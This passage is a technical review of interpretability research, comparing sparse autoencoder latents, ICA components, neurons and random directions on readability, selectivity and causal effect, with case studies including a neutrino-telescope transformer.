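Random texts are also too easy as negative examples. Few of them mention any landmark, so the label "famous landmarks" would distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge latent's activating texts from random ones almost as well as the correct label. Asking for the level of activation helps only if the test includes texts about other landmarks, such as the Eiffel Tower, for which the broader label would wrongly imply a strong response.

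Readers can also mistake a component's reasonable response for an error because they have seen text that the model had not yet processed. Liu and Han examined a passage that contrasts a bank with vaults and a bank of earth beside a river. At the second "bank", several components labelled as financial were active in GPT-2 Small. The model processes text from left to right, so it had not yet reached "of earth", and the earlier words pointed to finance.

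### Early comparisons with the raw directions

The first well-known comparison found that individual units were no easier to interpret than random directions. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated individual units in image classifiers, and at the images with the largest projections onto random directions. Within each set, the images seemed to share recognisable themes. The researchers concluded that the semantic information is in the space as a whole, not in the individual units.

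Network Dissection, the 2017 method that compares a unit's active region with labelled pixels, produced a different result. Bau and colleagues applied random rotations to a late convolutional layer of an AlexNet they had trained to recognise places. After a full rotation, about 80% fewer distinct concepts matched at least one direction, and partial rotations caused smaller losses. The rotated layer supports exactly the same linear classifiers as the original, so rotation only reduced how well single directions matched the concepts.

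The two results are compatible because they come from different tests. Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye whether a few images had something in common, and people are good at finding common themes. Network Dissection used a fixed list of concepts and many more activations, and it required a direction to respond in the right part of each picture. However, it counted a unit as a detector if the overlap (IoU) was above 0.04, which corresponds to an F1 of only about 0.08. Its experiment is good evidence that the unit axes are special in this layer, but weak evidence that the matching units were selective.

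This also fits the finding by Gurnee and colleagues that MLP neurons predicted compound terms better than random directions did. Both results come from layers with a privileged basis, which the residual stream lacks.

Cunningham and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They had a language model write labels for SAE latents, principal components, independent components, random directions and the layer's own units, then scored the labels. The SAE latents were the most readable. This result helped make SAEs popular, but the ICA baseline may have been weak, because it used the kind of standard software that Liu and Han consider unreliable on language-model activations.

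### SAE latents and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues made the comparison in a much larger model in 2024. They trained their SAE on the residual stream but compared its latents with MLP neurons, which are a stronger baseline than residual-stream coordinates.

They first checked whether the latents were copies of neurons. They took a random sample of latents from their SAE with about a million latents and calculated each one's correlation with every neuron in earlier layers. For 82% of the sampled latents, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so a linear prediction from that neuron would explain at most 9% of the latent's variance. They also inspected the best matches for some latents by hand and saw almost no resemblance in meaning between the latent and the neuron.

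They then compared readability in three ways. They inspected 50 random latents and 50 random neurons by hand, and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. Claude 3 Opus wrote labels for 100 of each and used them to predict new activations, and its predictions were significantly better for the latents. The latents also scored higher on the 0-to-3 rating than neurons from the preceding layer.

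Random sampling prevents the SAE from gaining an advantage by having more candidates for the best match. But the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from what Claude had learned, since SAEs trained on randomised language models also had readable latents. Sparsity may explain another part of the difference, because an SAE latent is inactive on most tokens, while a neuron may have many weak activations that no short label could explain. If setting weak activations to zero makes latents more specific, it might do the same for neurons, so comparing latents with thresholded neurons would be fairer.

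### Readability in image networks

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared more kinds of direction with one measure. For each direction, they took the five images with the highest values and used another image network to measure how similar these images were on average.

Klindt and colleagues checked the similarity measure against human judgement using an earlier experiment with online participants. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. The researchers used the measure to make the same choices. The results matched people's answers reasonably well in early layers, with an AUROC of up to 0.71, but less well in later ones. They therefore limited their main analysis to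 an early layer with 256 units in ResNet50, an image classifier.

The most readable directions came from K-means, which divides the activations into clusters and uses each cluster's centre as a direction. They averaged −0.0159 on the measure (higher is better, and the units are arbitrary), compared with −0.0188 for the best SAE. K-means also beat the individual units, PCA, ICA and NMF. Using 128, 256 or 512 clusters made little difference, so its advantage did not depend on having more directions than units.

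This comparison may favour clustering. A cluster's centre lies in a region with many similar activations, so the images with the highest values along it are likely to resemble one another. At an early layer, similar activations mostly mean similar colours and textures, which the image-similarity measure also captures. A direction could therefore combine green with fine texture, without being selective for either, and still be readable and score well because its top images all show grass.

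Klindt and colleagues addressed part of this concern by repeating the prediction test with images that produced less extreme values. Accuracy fell for both units and K-means directions, but it remained higher for K-means directions. The difference was largest when the test matched images by colour and smallest when it matched them by object class. They also found a gap between units and K-means directions in untrained networks, so some of the difference must come from the images and the network's architecture rather than from training.

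The sum of two units can also be more readable than either unit alone. Most sums scored lower than the better unit of the pair, but a good fraction scored higher, and some of these pairs were uncorrelated. Units that were already readable gained the least. So a direction that mixes two units doesn't necessarily mix two concepts.

### Separate directions for reading and writing

Most of these comparisons give each concept one direction. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* argues that a concept needs two, one along which the network writes it and another from which an observer can read it. Suppose the network writes concept 1 along (1, 0) and concept 2 along (0.71, 0.71). An activation with amounts a and b of the two concepts is (a + 0.71b, 0.71b). Its dot product with (1, 0) is a + 0.71b, which also depends on concept 2, while its dot product with (1,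 −1) is a, the amount of concept 1.

The reading direction determines which inputs activate a latent, so people label that direction. It can be selective even when the written directions overlap, if there are few enough concepts for each reading direction to be perpendicular to the written directions of all the other concepts. Someone who wants to change how much of a concept an activation contains should use the written direction instead.

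The method finds these pairs in image networks without labels. It groups small image patches so that each patch belongs to only a few groups, and each group's boundary gives a reading direction. It then uses the network's later layers to guide training. Training favours directions for which moving an activation to a point where every concept detector's output is uncertain also makes the network's class prediction uncertain.

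In a test with three known concepts in eight dimensions, each detector matched a different concept perfectly, with an IoU of 1.0. In real image networks, the paper reports that the directions often scored substantially better than those from PCA and NMF on measures of interpretability. The directions were labeled with an extended version of Network Dissection, so the results depend on which concepts the dataset's annotators included. The paper acknowledges that this can count against unsupervised methods, since a direction may track something the annotators didn't label. Unlike the paper's method, PCA and NMF use no information about the later layers, so a higher score alone doesn't show whether the clustering or this extra information is responsible.

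### How many ICA components can people label?

Liu and Han randomly drew 50 converged ICA components from each of three language models (GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base). The components came from the residual stream and the word embeddings. An expert labelled the side of each component with the strongest activation and rated how well the label fitted. Of the 150 components, 127 (85%) received a high-confidence label, with similar numbers in all three models. Another 8 received a medium-confidence label, 7 received a low-confidence label, and 8 had no clear interpretation.

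A second expert then tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new prompts and judged 121 to be supported and 6 partly supported. However, the second expert could see the first expert's labels, which makes agreement more likely than if both had worked independently.

Even a supported label could be much too broad. The first expert labelled one component "Scientific research, Citation". The second gave that label 9 out of 10 for support but suggested "scientific reference-title final period" instead. The component responded strongly at the end of a formatted reference to the paper *Attention Is All You Need*, but hardly at all to an ordinary sentence about the same paper. Someone relying on the first label would expect the component to respond throughout scientific articles.

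Most of the components tracked fairly simple patterns. Of the 143 that the experts could assign to a category, 98 responded mainly to a particular word, a short phrase or a surface form such as an initial letter. The others included components that responded to video-game discussions, clinical study protocols and repeated section headers.

The audit's main weakness is that nobody labelled random directions, principal components or raw coordinates with the same protocol. An 85% success rate is impressive only if other directions do worse, and a determined annotator might find patterns in many of them. The full list of components allows a partial check because it includes each component's excess kurtosis, which is near zero for random directions in these models. The table divides the 150 components at an excess kurtosis of 2.

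| Excess kurtosis | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 or above | 126 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Only one of the ten components that looked statistically like random directions received a high-confidence label, compared with 90% of the others. This suggests that truly random directions would also do poorly under this protocol. The evidence is limited because there were only ten such components and the annotation tool displayed the kurtosis, which could have influenced the experts. High kurtosis doesn't guarantee a clear label. For one component with an excess kurtosis of 75, the expert could say only that it involved apostrophes in some unknown pattern.

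### Latents that fire on many tokens

Random samples of latents also rarely include dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 latents. All but ten fire on 0.1% of tokens and have labels that score 0.9. The other ten fire on half of all tokens and have labels that score 0.1. The average score is 0.90, and a random sample of 100 latents would miss all ten dense latents about 90% of the time. Yet about 15 latents fire on an average token, and 5 of them are dense latents with low-scoring labels.

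Smith and colleagues therefore recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it fires. In this example, the weighted average is only 0.63. The weighted score better reflects what people see when they enter a sentence and look at the active latents. Smith and colleagues remark that these latents often don't seem to match a clear explanation.

For SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the residual stream of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the results depended on whether the average was weighted. Unweighted scores showed no clear pattern, but weighted scores fell for nearly all designs as the number of active latents per token rose. Within the SAEs examined more closely, latents that fired more often were generally less readable.

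They also tried to remove dense latents by changing the training penalty. A standard penalty on the number of active latents depends only on how often latents fire on average, so one very frequent latent costs the same as many rare ones with the same total. The new penalty adds a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

Σᵢ pᵢ (1 + pᵢ/p₀).

Here pᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i fires, and p₀ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. If p₀ is 0.1, the penalty for a latent that fires on half of all tokens is 3 instead of 0.5, while the penalty for one that fires on 0.1% of tokens barely changes. Adding the term largely eliminated dense latents but made reconstruction slightly worse, and weighted readability tended to improve.

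But the improvement may be superficial. Splitting a latent that fires on half of all tokens into five that each fire on a different 10% would lower the total penalty from 3 to 1, even if none of the five were easier to understand. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and also note that dense latents might represent something real that nobody has interpreted yet.

In *Dense Sparse Autoencoder Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that many dense latents came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. An SAE latent with a ReLU can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is rarely zero, one of the two will be active on almost every token. When Sun and colleagues removed the part of the activation space that the dense latents covered and trained a new SAE, far fewer dense latents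 appeared. This suggests that dense latents reflect the model's activations and are not just an artifact of training.

Some of the dense latents tracked the position of a token in the text, its part of speech or the main ideas of the surrounding passage. Others affected how certain the model was about the next token, or promoted words that began with a particular letter. Some mostly reconstructed a leading principal component. Some properties are relevant to almost every token, so an SAE can need dense latents to represent them.

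### When selectivity and readability part

Selective latents are often readable, and Liu and Han suggest one reason. They measured how much preceding text each ICA component needed before it responded, giving the model only the last token of each strong example, then the last two, and so on up to 11, until the component was again among the 15 most active with its original sign. Components with higher kurtosis usually needed less text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. A component that responds to one word is easy to label because the word appears in every example. A short excerpt won't show why a component fired if it depends on a sentence several lines earlier, even if it is just as selective.

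The same problem arises with dense latents, in a different form. A latent's value might depend only on how far a token is from the start of the document. Such a latent is perfectly selective for position, but its strongest examples could contain a recipe, a court ruling and a piece of code. A reader who sees only these excerpts would probably call it uninterpretable. In Liu and Han's audit, an expert with access to the original documents gave a high-confidence label to a component that responded near the start of a text, so the difficulty may lie in what readers are shown.

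The opposite error is a label that sounds convincing but describes the wrong property. The public catalogue Neuronpedia labelled one SAE latent in Gemma 2 2B as positive affirmations and encouragement. Liu and Han tested it on three cheerful sentences about someone's interests. Its activation was 99.5 for a woman who liked books, travel and beauty, 77.0 for a man with the same interests, and 40.8 for a man who liked cars, football and video games. Encouragement can't explain this drop, because the three sentences are about equally positive. The latent seems to respond partly to gender and partly to the interests, so a more accurate label would have to include both.

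## Whether the network uses its selective directions

A latent can predict a concept perfectly even if nothing later in the network depends on it. Suppose one neuron is active only when concept A is present, another is active only when concept B is present, and the next layer's output is three times the first neuron plus zero times the second. The second neuron is perfectly selective for B, but changing it never changes the output. If A and B usually occur together, the second neuron also predicts the output well. To find out whether the output depends on a latent, researchers have to change the latent's value and rerun the rest of the network.

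### Three kinds of intervention

*Ablation* fixes a latent at a constant, usually zero or its average over many inputs, so that it no longer carries information about the current input. *Patching* replaces the latent's value with its value on another input, such as the same sentence with a plural subject. *Steering* sets the latent to a value the researcher chooses, often far above its normal range, to see whether the concept appears in the output. With an SAE, researchers turn the changed latents back into an activation vector and usually add the part of the original activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, because the reconstruction error could otherwise change the output too.

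The choice of constant can affect the result of an ablation. A coordinate that always lies between 4.9 and 5.1 carries little information, but setting it to zero gives the next layer an input unlike any it received in training. Any damage would then reflect the unusual input rather than the loss of information.

Any of these interventions should change the behaviour linked to the concept and leave other behaviours unchanged. If ablating a latent for French raises a model's error by 5% on French text and by 5% on all other text, the model uses the latent, but not specifically for French.

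### Deleting class-selective units

An influential early study, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), found that selective units matter no more than other units. It tested three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. The researchers studied raw units, which in a convolutional network are feature maps (the responses of one filter across the picture). They scored each unit's selectivity with the class-mean index, which treats the class with the highest average activation as the preferred one. Then they set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the loss on test images rose.

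The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was 0.095 for the digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, deleting highly selective units did no more damage than deleting unselective ones. The results were similar when Morcos and colleagues replaced the selectivity index with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes.

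Most of the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Early layers typically detect simple properties, such as edges and colours, that help with many classes, so class selectivity may be the wrong thing to measure there. Morcos and colleagues caution that they tested selectivity for classes, not for simpler features.

Overall loss is also a poor measure of what a selective unit does. If ImageNet's 1,000 classes are equally common, removing a unit that ruined accuracy on only one class would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Removing a unit that helped slightly with every class could easily lower it more. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a study by Zhou and others that measured accuracy on each class separately. Deleting class-selective units reduced accuracy on particular classes,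 though not always on the classes those units preferred. Gains on other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged.

Redundancy is another problem for tests that delete one unit at a time. If two units respond to dogs and the next layer needs only one, deleting one has no effect unless the other is deleted too. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study in which deleting single units confirmed the results of Morcos and colleagues, but deleting many units together gave signs that selectivity was mildly beneficial.

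### Training networks to be less selective

Deletion also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training objective to

loss = classification loss − α × average class-mean index,

where the average covers all units except those in the output layer. A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it.

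In ResNet18 trained on a small version of ImageNet, discouraging selectivity with α at −1 lowered the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. With α at −3, the index was 0.12 and accuracy was back to about its original level. Reducing the index below 0.10 lowered accuracy increasingly. A similar network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20, almost to zero. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting tested, and ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% with α at 5.

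These results would mean little if the networks had only rotated their selective directions away from the unit axes, where the penalty could not detect them, so Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. First, they compared penalised and ordinary networks using canonical correlation analysis, which is unaffected by invertible linear changes of coordinates, including rotations. At all but the weakest penalty, penalised ResNet18 networks differed more from ordinary ones than from each other, so the difference was not just a rotation. Second, they searched for the most selective linear combinations of units and found that the maximum selectivity fell as the penalty grew.

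In the last two convolutional layers, however, the upper limit was nearly the same at every penalty, which Leavitt and Morcos attribute to the nearby output layer. A linear decomposition of those layers might still have found class-selective directions, even though individual units no longer showed that selectivity.

The experiment shows that an image classifier can work well with few class-selective units, but an ordinary classifier may still use the ones it has. Selective units may also be more useful during training than afterwards. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity is important for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data). It also cites follow-up work by Leavitt and Morcos in which more selective networks were more robust to adversarial attacks, and less selective ones were more robust to natural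 distortions of the image. Selective units can therefore help a network even if they don't raise its accuracy on ordinary test images.

### Scoring both results of an edit

RAVEL, the test that edits facts about cities, scores these two results separately and averages the scores. If an edit is meant to change the country of "Paris" to that of "Tokyo", the *cause* score is the share of questions about the country that the model now answers with "Japan". The *isolation* score is the share of questions about other attributes that it still answers as before.

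Averaging the cause and isolation scores can hide large differences between edits. An edit with a cause score of 0.5 and an isolation score of 1.0 gets 0.75, and so does one with 0.75 on both. Replacing the whole activation vector for "Paris" with the one for "Tokyo" could get a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0, which average to 0.5, the same as making no edit.

A high score on both parts still does not prove that any single latent is selective, because RAVEL's mask can select many latents at once. This may help explain why soft-frozen SAEs matched trained ones at editing in tests by Korznikov and colleagues. Targeted probe perturbation also subtracts side effects from the intended effect, but proved unreliable as a score.

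A low isolation score is ambiguous too. If the model infers a city's language from its country, a perfect edit of the country should also change the language. The side effect would then come from this inference, not from a latent that mixes two concepts.

### Selective latents for correlated concepts

A test with several labelled concepts can compare how selective a latent looks with how selective its effects are. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated about 380,000 sentences from a set of grammatical rules and labelled each with four concepts:

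- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other).

One sentence, for example, has a brilliant scientist celebrating remarkable findings, which makes it active, present, positive and about science.

Two concepts that are independent in the test may be correlated in an SAE's training data. Mueller and colleagues varied this correlation by adding training sentences that were both scientific and positive, which raised the correlation between these two properties from 0 to as much as 1. The concepts were always uncorrelated in the test sentences, so an SAE that had merged science with positive sentiment would do worse on the test.

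Mueller and colleagues trained several SAE designs on activations from the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. One design, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from the difference between the activations for two sentences, and its developers proved that it can recover the concepts that vary between them. Mueller and colleagues trained this one on the final layer instead, which makes comparisons with the other designs less exact.

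For each concept, they found the latent most correlated with it and measured that correlation on the test sentences. Supervised probes did best until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. The shift autoencoder and the TopK SAE were generally the best unsupervised methods. Scores for probes and SpaDE (the distance-based design discussed earlier) held steady until the training correlation passed 0.5, and the shift autoencoder's score held steady beyond that. Moderate correlation between concepts therefore lowered scores less than the theory of independent components might suggest.

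Most latents also looked selective. All the SAE designs did well on the disentanglement score, which is high when a latent helps predict only one concept, and the raw activations did not. But completeness was low, so most concepts were spread over several latents. K-sparse probes generally stopped improving at about 10 latents per concept, although the concepts were simple and the sentences were written to a template.

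Mueller and colleagues also compared latents with raw residual-stream coordinates at equal k, which the earlier probing studies had not done. On Gemma, TopK and shift autoencoder latents predicted the concepts better than the same number of coordinates. ReLU SAE latents did not, and their probes were still improving between 10 and 50 latents. Roughly half of the latents in these ReLU SAEs were active on any input, so they were hardly sparse. On Pythia, the raw coordinates were much more competitive, perhaps because ten coordinates are a larger share of its smaller activation vector.

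### Steering the same latents

If most latents predict only one concept, one might expect steering them to change only that concept. Mueller and colleagues expected this too. They took the latent with the highest correlation for each concept value, such as "science", and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. A probe on the model's final layer then measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. For latent i, the steering selectivity is

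|Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|,

where Δᵢᵢ is the change in the intended value and the sum covers the values of all other concepts. For "science", the sum includes the two voices, two tenses and three sentiments, but not the other domains, because raising one domain has to lower the rest. The score can be above 1.

The table gives the average selectivity for SAEs trained with a weak or a strong correlation between science and positive sentiment.

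| SAE | Training correlation | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Shift autoencoder | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Shift autoencoder | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

In every row, the side effects together were larger than the intended effect. The score depends on the number of concept values, so a latent that changed all of them equally would score 1/7 for a domain target and 1/9 for a tense target. A score of 0.25 therefore means that the intended effect was about twice the average side effect, and 0.84 means it was roughly six to eight times as large. Steering was partly selective, but far less selective than the disentanglement scores suggested. The best single latents scored as high as 1.29, so some concepts were much easier to steer separately than others.

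Mueller and colleagues also tested whether the poor selectivity came from choosing latents by their correlation with the input. They cite work by Arad and others, who found that the latents that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. When Mueller and colleagues instead chose the latents with the strongest effect on the final probe, the intended effects grew, but selectivity was generally slightly lower.

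One likely reason is that correlations and probes test only the SAE's encoder directions, while steering uses its decoder directions. A latent can detect one concept without interference from others and still have a decoder direction that is associated with several concepts in later layers.

When Mueller and colleagues steered two latents together, the change in a concept's log-odds almost exactly equalled the sum of the changes from steering each one alone, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case. For example, if one latent raises the log-odds of "science" by 3 and another raises them by 0.5 as a side effect, steering both raises them by about 3.5. The latents did not interact, but each still affected several concepts, so showing that two latents act separately does not show that either is selective.

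The scores may exaggerate the problem for ordinary inputs, because steering at five times the highest activation goes far outside the normal range. Some side effects could also reflect associations that the language models learned from their training text, where scientific writing may differ from fantasy in tense and voice. The paper's steering scores cover only SAEs, so they don't show whether SAEs improved on the raw representation. Steering along raw coordinates or supervised directions in the same way would be a useful comparison.

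### Why MLP neurons are a stronger baseline

Whether a decomposition appears to help depends on which raw coordinates researchers compare it with. An MLP block multiplies the values of its neurons by a matrix and adds the resulting output to the residual stream. The neurons form a privileged basis, but the coordinates of the output and the residual stream do not.

Rotating the neurons' axes changes what the network computes. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). But rotating (1, −1) first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The output isn't tied to its particular axes in this way.

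A simple mechanism can look complicated when it is described in output coordinates instead of neurons. Suppose a single neuron controls whether a verb is singular, and the block writes the neuron's value h as 0.1h in each of 100 output coordinates. A later layer recovers h by multiplying each coordinate by 0.1 and adding the results. One neuron is enough to explain the behaviour, but it takes 90 output coordinates to recover 90% of the effect.

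Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a gap of about this size in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for small sets of units, called circuits, that account for subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "have" and not "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They used four sentence templates, each with 300 sentence pairs for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it.

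They measured the difference m between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verbs. To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m with the full model − m with everything ablated).

Suppose m is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything ablated and 4.6 with only the circuit intact. Faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula with the circuit ablated and the rest intact. Despite its name, it should be close to 0, because a high value would mean that units outside the circuit can produce the behaviour without it.

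At similar levels of faithfulness and completeness, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, and circuits of SAE latents were somewhat smaller still. Arora and colleagues then closed the gap between neurons and latents by changing how they chose the units.

### Choosing the neurons for a circuit

Researchers cannot test every set of neurons, so they estimate each neuron's effect from gradients and keep the neurons with the largest estimates. Arora and colleagues first used Integrated Gradients. This method moves a neuron's value in small steps from its value on the sentence with the other verb form to its value on the original sentence. It averages the gradient over these steps and multiplies that average by the total change in value. Ten steps require ten gradient calculations, and the estimates can be noisy in deep networks.

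The alternative, RelP, needs only one calculation. It treats the attention pattern, the normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinear function as fixed for the current input, which makes the rest of the network much closer to linear. In Llama, each neuron's value is the product of two quantities that both depend on the input. Multiplying an input by its gradient would count such a product twice (for x², it gives x × 2x = 2x²), so RelP halves the gradient at these points. It uses the simplified network only to choose neurons, and the final test runs on the original model.

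With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly matching the SAEs. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. Llama has more than 450,000 MLP neurons at each token, so the circuit is a tiny fraction of them. RelP improved results only slightly for SAEs trained on MLP outputs and not at all for those trained on the residual stream.

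Arora and colleagues also found much smaller circuits with neurons than with MLP outputs when they chose the units without paired sentences, and when they tested Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. On the Gemma models, neurons performed similarly to SAEs, and making the SAEs wider had little effect on circuit size.

The apparent benefit of the same SAE can thus vary greatly with the baseline. It seems to make circuits at least 100 times smaller when compared with MLP outputs, but the benefit is small compared with neurons chosen with Integrated Gradients and nearly disappears compared with neurons chosen with RelP. Unlike neurons, the SAE also leaves a reconstruction error, which a circuit may need to include as an extra, unexplained unit.

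This affects how to interpret the other comparisons. The baseline that Mueller and colleagues label "neuron" consists of residual-stream coordinates, the same weak baseline that Fereidouni and colleagues used. But the residual stream also contains information from attention and the word embeddings, so MLP neurons can't replace a decomposition of the whole stream.

### Small circuits and readable circuits

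A defender of SAEs could reply that a small circuit is only useful if people can understand its parts. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They published automatic labels for the neurons in one agreement circuit, and many of the labels have no obvious connection to grammar. Some are about train stations, names of academics or the chemical industry.

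Some of the neurons looked more relevant on closer inspection. The automatic label for one included the Portuguese word "podem", meaning "they can". When Arora and colleagues read the examples that activated the neuron most strongly, they found that negative values corresponded to plural subjects in English, while positive values seemed to correspond to plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. The neuron seems to be related to grammatical number, which its label didn't include. However, they describe only five of the circuit's 500 neurons in this detail.

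They had more success with a question that requires two steps, naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method found 257 neurons. They picked 23 by hand that had especially meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the groups' labels. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering a single neuron from the "say a capital" group changed the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. This is good evidence that the model uses some readable neurons, but the 23 are only 9% of the circuit, so they provide little evidence about how readable the rest is.

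The agreement task is also too narrow to test selectivity. A neuron that responds to plural subjects, chemistry and train stations could work well in the circuit, because the test sentences vary only in grammatical number. Faithfulness and completeness measure whether the circuit controls the choice of verb, not whether ablating it leaves other behaviours intact. SAE latents might have fewer unrelated uses than neurons even if circuits of both kinds were the same size. Arora and colleagues did not compare them on this, and the steering results from Mueller and colleagues suggest that intervening on SAE latents would have side effects too.

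## When unselective directions still explain something: case studies

There is a simple argument that an unselective decomposition does not make a network easier to interpret. Explaining a concept would take many latents, each of which would also respond to other concepts, so a person would have to describe dozens of latents, none of which would have a simple description. The raw coordinates already have the same problems.

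Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. If describing a concept takes 30 latents but 200 raw coordinates, the decomposition has made the concept easier to explain. A group of latents can have a simple description even when the individual latents don't. A latent that mixes two concepts may also be what a later layer uses, as in the earlier sum-direction example. Networks trained on scientific data are good test cases because researchers can calculate many of the relevant properties instead of relying on human judgement.

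### Clean and noisy events in a neutrino telescope

IceCube detects neutrinos with light sensors buried in Antarctic ice. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studies PolarBERT, an eight-layer transformer that predicts the direction a neutrino came from using the light pulses from one event. The raw representation is the 256 residual-stream coordinates that summarise the event after the last layer. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on this representation, with about 16 latents active per event. Replacing the raw vector with the SAE's reconstruction changed the predicted direction by only 0.65° on average, compared with 56° for replacing it with the average vector.

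IceCube marks a pulse as auxiliary if no neighbouring sensor on the same string recorded light within a microsecond, because such pulses are more likely to be noise. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues called an event clean if auxiliary pulses made up less than 5% of both its pulses and its total charge, which measures the light detected. They called it auxiliary-dominated if auxiliary pulses made up over 90% of its pulses and over 80% of its charge.

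Auxiliary-dominated events also tend to be dim, so a latent that tracked only brightness would seem to detect clean events. To rule this out, they recalculated each latent's AUROC after matching events on total charge, pulse count, the number of non-auxiliary pulses and the neutrino's true direction. Clean events were 15 times as common among one latent's strongest activations as in the whole sample, but its AUROC was 0.60 and fell to 0.51 after matching. This latent fired on only 1.4% of events, which also keeps its AUROC low, so the test may reject some latents that are precise but insensitive.

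Two latents for clean events passed, as did one for auxiliary-dominated events. The table compares the tenth principal component (PC10) with the best of these and with a latent whose average activation rises with charge.

| Events to detect | Direction | AUROC | AUROC after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | SAE latent | 0.911 | 0.787 |
| Clean | PC10 | 0.846 | 0.727 |
| Auxiliary-dominated | SAE latent | 0.840 | 0.854 |
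| Auxiliary-dominated | PC10 | 0.847 | 0.845 |
| High charge | SAE latent | 0.532 | 0.516 |
| High charge | PC10 | 0.848 | 0.750 |

PC10 is not selective, since it separates all three kinds of event from their opposites. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues consider the SAE's separate latents for clean and auxiliary activity an advantage. The advantage is modest, since PC10 was as good as the auxiliary latent, far better than the brightness latent and only 0.06 worse than the clean latent. The clean latent also mixes two properties, because it distinguishes bright from dim events with an AUROC of 0.82 even among clean events.

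Part of the separation may come from the SAE's design. Clean and auxiliary-dominated events are opposite ends of one scale, and a non-negative latent can cover only one end. Splitting PC10 into a positive and a negative half, as Liu and Han did with ICA components, would also give one number for each end. PCA therefore gave much of the same information as the SAE. The study reports no scores for single raw coordinates, so it is unclear how much either method improved on them.

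The selective latents were also less reproducible than the general trend. An equivalent of the clean latent appeared in all four training runs and passed every control in three, but the auxiliary latent passed in only one. But in every run, as the share of auxiliary pulses rose, more than 100 latents became steadily less active and more than 100 became steadily more active. Most of these latents are too weak to detect either kind of event on their own.

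### When a concept really is spread out

The no-gain argument works better for the shape of an event. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found no single latent that passed their tests for it, so they trained linear probes to predict several measures of shape. The table gives R², the share of variance that a probe predicts on new events. The last column shows how many latents a probe needed to reach 90% of the R² of a probe that uses all of them.

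| Property | Raw vector | All latents | Best latent | Latents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 32 |
| Linearity | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 128 |
| Vertical spread | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 256 |
| Concentration of charge | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 256 |

For vertical spread and charge concentration, the probe needed 256 latents, as many as the raw vector has coordinates. Smaller sets may exist, because the search added latents one at a time and could have missed them. But the SAE seems to have added nothing for these two concepts, since a linear probe on the raw vector was at least about as accurate for every property and doesn't require describing 256 latents.

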